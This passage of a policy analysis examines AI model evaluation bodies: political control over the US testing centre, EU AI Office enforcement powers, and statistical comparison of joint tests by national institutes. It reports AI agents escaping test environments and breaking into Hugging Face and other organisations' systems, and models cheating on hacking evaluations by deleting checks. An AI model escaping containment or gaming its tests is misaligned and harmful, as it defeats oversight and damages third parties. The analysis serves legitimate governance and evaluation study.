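In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday and had left by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reports that anonymous sources told the Washington Post the White House had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had changed its mind.

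It was reasonable to worry about Burns, because he would have overseen tests of models from two former employers. He could have recused himself from those tests, but he would then have missed some of the centre's most important work. If the anonymous accounts are right, the White House objected to his connection with a company it disliked and would not have minded a connection with one it favoured. Other staff might then reasonably conclude that their jobs depended on the administration's opinion of particular developers.

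Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting director, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, though the department said publicly only that Fall had resigned.

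### An executive order that left the centre out

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a new process for testing advanced models and gave the main responsibility to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order required them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director but did not mention the centre.

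The agencies first develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

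This arrangement gives the NSA a great deal of power over the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The paper proposed bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. The NSA may also want to use these models. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. If the NSA does want a model for its own work, it might be reluctant to delay the model's release to trusted partners, or might prefer to keep the model's abilities secret.

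The other agencies may provide little check. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

On 9 June the Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House. They were reportedly worried that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would still test models and share the results within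 the government. Asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Objections came from both parties. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted that the government had to protect critical infrastructure, but asked it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

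The centre's tests did not seem to have much influence inside the government either. By July the Commerce Department had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the centre appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described a clash between Bessent and Cairncross.

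That episode makes the framework look less voluntary, because a developer that is free to refuse a test still knows the government can take its model off the market by other means.

### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for developers. An unnamed White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House did not publish the text. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. The official said the administration would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified. According to Forlini (2026), only a select group of companies would know the details.

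Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from unnamed people whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed after meetings at the White House on 4 August. They said the framework applied only to closed models (those the public cannot download) that had state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risks. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

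If this account is right, outsiders cannot tell which agency is responsible for a finding. In Washington's crime laboratory, SNA International could reconstruct who had examined the cartridge cases and who had changed the report. That would be much harder for a review shared among several offices under rules the public cannot read.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the rules. This was reasonable, since they would have to hand over valuable models and needed to know how the government would protect them. But it let the companies being assessed help shape rules that most outside researchers and many smaller companies could not read.

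### Moving closer to the White House

In October The Information, a technology news site, cited an unnamed White House official in reporting that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. On that account, the White House was already helping to run the centre around the time Burns left and before the public reports stopped.

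In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. The October and November stories may describe the same arrangement.

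Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could now be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, and that decisions on matters such as bioweapons might become political. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. The concern that the White House decides which findings the public sees has better support, because Cairncross reportedly helped stop the public reports and would now supervise some of the centre's leaders directly.

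Others thought the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the Mythos episode suggests that distance from the White House had left the centre with little influence. The British institute also benefits from its links with the centre of government, as Jade Leung's two jobs showed, but it continued to publish at least some of its findings.

The informality of the American arrangement is a separate problem. A White House official could ask for a change to a report by telephone, while the Commerce Department remained officially responsible for the report. If the president formally moved the centre into the White House, there would be an official order, and Congress would know whom to question.

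### Selective publication and the Chinese models

The centre has said a lot publicly about Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to research them and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how far they repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

The centre's first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". In December 2025 the centre scored another set of models by the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agreed with. As a good laboratory should, NIST (2025) warned that these scores were not comparable with the earlier ones because the centre had added questions.

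Later results gave less support to claims of American dominance. In 2026 the centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Eight months is a short lead in this field, and nothing about the figure suggests that the centre adjusted its tests to favour American companies.

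The June pause did not stop these reports. NIST lists evaluations of two Chinese models released after the pause began, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, although the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

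Even if each of these tests is sound, the published record can still be misleading. Suppose the centre tests 20 American and 20 Chinese models and finds serious weaknesses in five of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will learn of five Chinese models with serious weaknesses and no American ones. They also couldn't infer anything about a particular American model from the lack of a published result, because the centre would publish nothing whether the model passed or failed. Accreditation would not solve this, because assessors check how a laboratory tests and reports to its customer, and the customer here is the government, which decides what to publish.

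Security is a reasonable argument for treating the two groups differently. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so attackers can look for its weaknesses themselves, and companies considering it need a warning. An American developer can still fix a closed model before release, and a detailed report might show attackers where to look in the meantime. This argument supports delaying publication until the developer has fixed the problem, but it is a weaker reason for never publishing. The government could also withhold the details and still name the models the centre has tested.

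It also does not easily explain a gap that Khanna pointed out in August. Citing press reports, he wrote that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Those results would be of little use to a hacker. The explanation may be innocent, since the joint report on Kimi K3 was a preliminary assessment of cyber abilities only. But readers cannot tell whether the centre dropped the test, ran out of time or had results that somebody did not want to release. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September.

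The centre could tell the public more about its unpublished work without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish a list of every model it tests, with the date, the subjects covered and whether a report exists. When officials withhold a report, the list could show which office made the decision and when it would reconsider.

### NIST's separate testing platform

On 27 July 2026 another part of NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary service for testing models on data that NIST keeps private. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the service (NIST, 2026), which began with three image analysis tasks.

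Withholding the data addresses a common weakness of AI tests. Developers train models on text and images, much of it from the internet, so the training data may include published tests and their answers. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that models process the data inside an isolated environment and that NIST scores them all with the same metrics. Developers learn how their models compare with others on the same data, while that data stays out of training, according to NIST (2026).

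NIST calls this "blind data", but only the contents of the test are secret. Developers who submit a model to AITE know it is being tested, whereas examiners at the Houston laboratory do not know when they are being tested. AITE also tests models, not the people who evaluate them as Houston's programme does, so it cannot show whether CAISSI's staff would find a dangerous ability that another team had missed.

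AITE is also a poor substitute for the centre's missing reports. It tests image analysis, which is very different from testing whether a model can break into a power company, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described it as a way to analyse safety. Still, its fixed tasks and common scoring leave less room for argument over how much effort the evaluator made. CAISSI could use withheld data in the same way for the more routine parts of its work.

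### What Congress could protect

Congress has never passed a law setting out the centre's duties, so an administration can change or ignore them fairly easily. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would double the centre's regular funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer argued that such a law would help protect the centre from political influence.

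It would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop the White House from replacing its director or holding back its reports. The obvious additional safeguard would be to give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for good cause. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* bears directly on that idea. It arose when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, although the law allowed him to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court had upheld that law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump's lawyers argued that a president must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power, and in September 2025 the Court let him keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case.

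If a president can dismiss commissioners at will, Congress cannot protect an AI regulator by putting a commission in charge. A single director would be in an even weaker position, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the sole head of the federal consumer finance agency from dismissal. A director who only tested models might have a better case for protection, because the Court allowed it in 1988 for a subordinate official with limited duties, but it is unclear how broadly that ruling applies today.

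A draft bill by two House members would give the centre $100 million and the job of licensing private auditors of AI models. But the more power Congress gives the centre over companies, the more easily a president could claim the right to dismiss its director.

Congress could instead protect the centre's work by requiring it to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time, and to give a congressional committee the full report whenever officials withheld it on security grounds. Congress could also extend civil service protection to the technical staff, much as North Dakota's attorney general proposed for the director of the state crime laboratory. A president might still appoint a compliant director, but that director would have to break the law to keep a bad result from Congress.

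## The EU AI Office: an evaluator inside the enforcement authority

The European Union's AI Office can demand models from developers, while the British and American institutes test models that developers agree to hand over. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine developers under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The EU has thus combined testing models and regulating developers, two jobs that British MPs want separate bodies to do.

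### What changed on 2 August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers to offer access to their models, much as AISI does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that when OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a spokesperson welcomed the company's transparency. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

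On 2 August the AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. These duties had applied for a year, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until then.

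According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It may check whether the developer is obeying the Act, but only if the Commission has already requested information and received too little. It may also investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This second ground does not depend on an earlier request, so in an urgent case the office could evaluate the model without requesting information first. On either ground, it must first consult a board of the member states' representatives. Any request for access to the model must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing.

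The detailed rules came into force on 10 August. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and any access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal the tests, whereas AISI has to negotiate for that protection.

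A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. Unlike any British public body, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

### Outside experts and the scientific panel

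The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission may therefore appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has previously done evaluations for it. This check is sensible because an expert who relies on repeat work from an enforcement authority may lean towards the results the authority wants. But the rules do not say how much earlier work is too much.

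They also do not cover the expert's next job. Outside lawyers and technical experts who see a case's confidential files on a developer's behalf must tell the Commission if they join that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The regulation places no similar duty on the experts who test the model.

A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Laboratories can also object to their UKAS assessors.

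The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years. By a simple majority, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask for information from a developer, but the office may refuse requests it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. It must give the panel its reasons. That is more than the Washington crime laboratory's advisory board got when it asked for case files, but in both cases the body under scrutiny, or its close colleagues, controls what the scientists see.

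The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. An earlier draft required members to have no conflicts of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from model developers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The stricter rule might have excluded many of the people who know most about testing these models.

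The panel's rules protect it better from developers than from the Commission. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in model testing. In November 2026, the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* still listed him as a member. If he holds both positions, he can vote to send the office an alert and then advise it on how to respond. His expertise may be useful in both roles, but he is a less independent check on the office than a member who does not work for it.

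### When a developer must bring in outside evaluators

The Commission does not have to do all the testing itself. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter commits them to outside tests as well as their own. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

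These evaluators should get enough time, information and computing power, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is at least twice as long as AISI planned for its first tier of tests. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

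A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. It must score no higher on simple capability tests, and the developer must see no new kind of danger and no other sign of materially greater risk.
- The developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

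The first exception should rarely cover a developer's most capable new model, since such a model would normally score higher than its predecessors. The second is easier to abuse, because a developer could offer terms that few evaluators would accept and then report that it had found none. The developer has to justify the lack of outside testing to the AI Office, but normally only by the day of release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, and the interim report need not include the justification. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the office learned why no outsider had tested it.

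The code also does not require evaluators to be accredited or to pass a proficiency test, though private accreditation schemes might provide these checks. Developers may choose their own evaluators if they explain the choice.

After release, developers promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, again with an exception for similarly safe models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

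### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of these powers came from events just before they took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

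Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not escape. She did not name the companies.

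On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. On that account, the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models in this matter. If it finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for evaluating a model to check compliance.

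Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies under the Act, because it exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code of Practice slightly supports the Commission's argument, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The companies could also point out that the incidents happened before the Commission had the power to fine them, although a failure to assess risks might have continued after 2 August.

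*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be a good reason for this, but an authority that both tests and prosecutes should explain how it chooses its cases.

### A laboratory in the prosecutor's office

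A crime laboratory in a prosecutor's office tests evidence for the people who decide whom to charge. The AI Office has a similar position within the Commission, except that the Commission also decides whether the developer has broken the law and how large the fine should be. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission also has a stake in the result. When the incidents became public, one of its officials said they showed how important it was for developers to put monitoring in place. A finding against OpenAI or Anthropic would suggest that the Act works, while a finding that the Act did not apply would expose a gap in a law the Commission had promoted as a world first. Even honest evaluators could read an ambiguous test in a way that suits their employer, as crime laboratory analysts who saw themselves as part of the prosecution's team may have done.

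A large advantage of this arrangement is that a developer cannot lawfully end an evaluation by withdrawing its cooperation. But developers now have reason to be careful about what they volunteer. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and so does an invitation to a "structured dialogue", the conversation about internal testing and safeguards that the AI Office may hold before it asks for a model. A sensible company would bring its lawyers to that conversation, and an engineer who might have mentioned an odd result to AISI would probably not mention it to the AI Office.

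The evidence so far does not show how strong this effect is. Both companies briefed the Commission early, but its new powers were only days away and the news was about to become public anyway. Their voluntary documents later proved inadequate, which could reflect caution or a disagreement about how much was enough. Developers that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so at least some bad news should reach the office whether or not they trust it.

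The Commission's main safeguards apply once it has reached a provisional view. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see redacted versions of the documents that the findings mention, and a limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file. A large AI developer is much better placed than a criminal defendant to expose a mistake, because it can hire experts whom few defendants could afford and can rerun the tests on its own model.

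However, the developer has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. Suppose that AI Office staff run a test five times, the model breaks out once, and the findings describe only that run. The regulation does not specify whether the other four runs are part of the file or internal documents. The Washington laboratory kept contradictory results of this kind from prosecutors. The right to reply applies to the preliminary findings that come before a fine. The regulation sets out no equivalent procedure for an urgent order to keep a model off the market, even though such an order might cost a developer more.

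Neither of the two implementing regulations requires the AI Office to separate the staff who test a model from those who build the case against its developer. The office could separate them without a new law. The case team would tell the testers which question to answer and provide any technical details they needed, but not which answer would support the case. The testers would write down their methods and scoring rules in advance, as AISI does, and record their results before the case team saw them. The developer's outside experts would then receive every run, including those in which the testers found nothing wrong.

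## Joint testing by national AI institutes as an interlaboratory comparison

A model's score depends partly on who tests it, so a second institute's result is a useful check on the first. National AI institutes have run joint tests since late 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the end of 2025, the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom had become its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

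### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results. All three institutes used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. Only the American institute ran a third test, in 14 languages, so that test allowed no comparison between institutes.

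| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be. If the model runs out of space before it states its answer, it gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct.

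The exchange worked well for finding errors but was a poor test of competence, because technical staff from the three institutes met every week and corrected the results together. In a proficiency test, each laboratory reports its result before seeing anyone else's and is judged on that first answer. Singapore would have reported 89.9 per cent if it had worked alone.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by 9.4 points because the institutes had deliberately varied their prompts to see how much this mattered, not because of errors that debugging could fix. The American institute had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two gave it basic instructions, which Singapore's institute supplemented with four examples and Britain's used without examples.

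### How ordinary laboratories score a comparison

The pilot did not grade the institutes. The organiser of a proficiency test normally does grade the participants, often with a z score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation reflects how much spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z score of 2 or more in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or more the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

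Suppose five institutes run the same 400-task test on one model and report scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 74 per cent. The organiser takes the middle result, 62, as the assigned value and allows a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The first four institutes have z scores between −0.5 and 0.25. The fifth has a z score of (74 − 62)/4 = 3, which reaches the action limit.

With so few institutes, the organiser should set the standard deviation beforehand or estimate it by a method that outliers barely affect. If the organiser used the ordinary average and standard deviation of the five results, the outlier would raise the average to 64 and the standard deviation to 5.7, so its own z score would fall to about 1.8. The largest possible z score among *n* laboratories, calculated this way, is (*n* − 1)/√*n*. With five institutes the maximum is 1.8, so none could trigger a warning, however wrong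 its result. With ten, the network's whole membership, the maximum is 2.8, so none could reach the action limit.

A second score takes account of how precise each laboratory claims to be:

E_n = (result − reference) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here U is the expanded uncertainty, which means the laboratory is about 95 per cent confident that the true value lies within U of its result. A laboratory fails if E_n is above 1 or below −1.

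In a model test, part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Another 400 tasks of the same kind would have included a few more, or a few fewer, that the model could solve. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 74 per cent on 400 tasks, this is 2.2 points, and doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of about 4.4. If the reference value of 62 has an uncertainty of 2, then:

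E_n = (74 − 62) / √(4.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.5

The fifth institute fails this test too. It could have passed by reporting a larger uncertainty, as 15 points would lower E_n to 0.8. Organisers can use z scores alongside E_n to identify laboratories that pass only because they report large uncertainties.

When all the institutes use the same tasks, an easy set raises everyone's score, so sampling error largely cancels out when one institute's score is subtracted from another's. The formula for E_n treats the two uncertainties as independent and therefore understates the disagreement. On GSM8K, the final British and American scores differed by 1.6 points. The quoted margins are about one standard error for the test's 1,319 questions, and doubling them gives a borderline E_n of about 1. But because both institutes asked the same questions, a gap of some 20 questions may well reflect a difference in method.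 One possible cause is the worked examples, since only Singapore and the United States used the same set.

Sampling uncertainty does not cover differences in prompting. If the SQuAD2.0 margins are also standard errors, comparing the American result with the British one gives an E_n of about 9. An organiser who relied on that score alone would conclude that at least one of two competent institutes had failed badly.

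### When the outlier is right

A careless analyst may read the alcohol concentration of a blood sample too high or too low. A careless evaluator of an AI model is more likely to score it too low, because a bad prompt can hide an ability but can't easily create one. The institute that reported 74 per cent may therefore have been better at elicitation and made no error. The other four may agree closely because they used similar, mediocre prompts and all underestimated the model.

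The pilot fits this pattern, since the institute that worked hardest on its prompts got the highest SQuAD2.0 score. For a dangerous ability, a high score matters even if nobody else has matched it yet, because attackers can also spend weeks on their prompts and may do better than the average of the five government institutes.

But a high score can also be wrong. If a team repeatedly adjusts its prompts on the same questions it reports, the prompts will suit those questions unusually well. The grader may also be too lenient, or the model may cheat, for example by finding the answers online or deleting a check that its program would fail. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

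The five institutes could resolve the discrepancy by having the outlier share its prompts, tools and transcripts. If the other four then also score about 74, they had underestimated the model. If they still score about 62, or the transcripts show cheating, the outlier has to explain its higher score. An organiser could also run two rounds. In the first, all the institutes would use identical prompts, to test whether they can carry out the same procedure. In the second, each would have the same time and computing budget to get the best score it honestly could, to test how well it elicits the model's capabilities.

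The network drew a similar distinction in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers in a comparable way but let prompts and settings vary when they want to know what a model is capable of. To prevent over-tuning, evaluators should typically adjust their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and report results only on the 20 to 30 per cent they have not looked at. Reporting on fewer tasks reduces precision. If the fifth institute held back 100 of the 400 tasks for the final score, its expanded uncertainty would double to about 8.8 points.

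### Translators and graders

The network's second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates it to February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Institutes from every member except the United States translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick the model. Singapore ran them on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Staff at the institutes then judged the answers in languages they knew.

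Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the closest the exercise came to an interlaboratory comparison. The main results come from a single run per language, with different annotators for nearly every language, so a gap between the Korean and French results could come from the model, the translation or the annotators.

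Differences in language and law caused problems. A request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Annotators in Canada found that a prompt meant to test copyright safeguards with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work there, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. Two institutes could therefore give the same answer opposite marks and both be right under their own country's law.

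The choice of grader mattered even more. Vij and colleagues used a third language model to grade the answers and compared its grades with those of human annotators. Of 400 Japanese answers from one model, the automated grader rated 90 per cent acceptable and the humans 80 per cent. All 40 disagreements were over answers that the grader accepted and the humans rejected. Across the exercise, the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

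With a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier example, a ten-point gap gives a z score of 2.5. Two institutes could get identical answers from a model and still differ by more than the warning limit because one used an automated grader. The true gap may be wider, because the Japanese annotators could see the automated verdicts as they worked and may have deferred to some of them.

In the third exercise, which tested AI agents in July 2025, the organisers kept those verdicts out of the main annotation sheet. Singapore again ran the tests for one half of the exercise, this time with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model acted safely in an average of 46 per cent of tasks across nine languages, and another in 23 per cent. Two automated graders disagreed with the human annotators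 in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. In the earlier multilingual exercise, the highest disagreement rate for any language was 19 per cent.

Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to judge a whole series of actions. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed them for starting the task, while some automated graders passed them because they hadn't finished it. Human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. At a pass rate of 46 per cent, the expanded uncertainty is about 8 points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

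### Settings, attempts and broken tasks

The other half of the July 2025 exercise tested hacking. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two public sets of puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles and Intercode has 79, most of them easier. The three bodies agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, the same tools, the same randomness setting and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They then changed one setting at a time, dividing the variations among themselves.

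This was an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but it compared settings more than institutes. The choice of puzzle set had by far the largest effect. Changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many different commands on Intercode, while its average score fell by 39 per cent. Temperature had little effect on Model F, perhaps because the testers had also limited its choice of words in other ways. In their closing recommendations, Seah and colleagues describe Model F as the sensitive model, which contradicts their detailed results.

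Doubling the token budget brought almost no improvement. But newer models use extra computing power much better. UK AISI has since reported that raising the limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. If an organiser now fixed the budget at the 2025 level, the institutes would agree closely on a score that is too low.

Chance also played a large part. On roughly half of the Intercode puzzles, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two institutes that each made one attempt at such a puzzle could easily disagree even with identical methods. Repeated attempts reduced the uncertainty, but only up to about five per puzzle. Further attempts reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not the uncertainty that comes from using only 79 puzzles to represent hacking in general.

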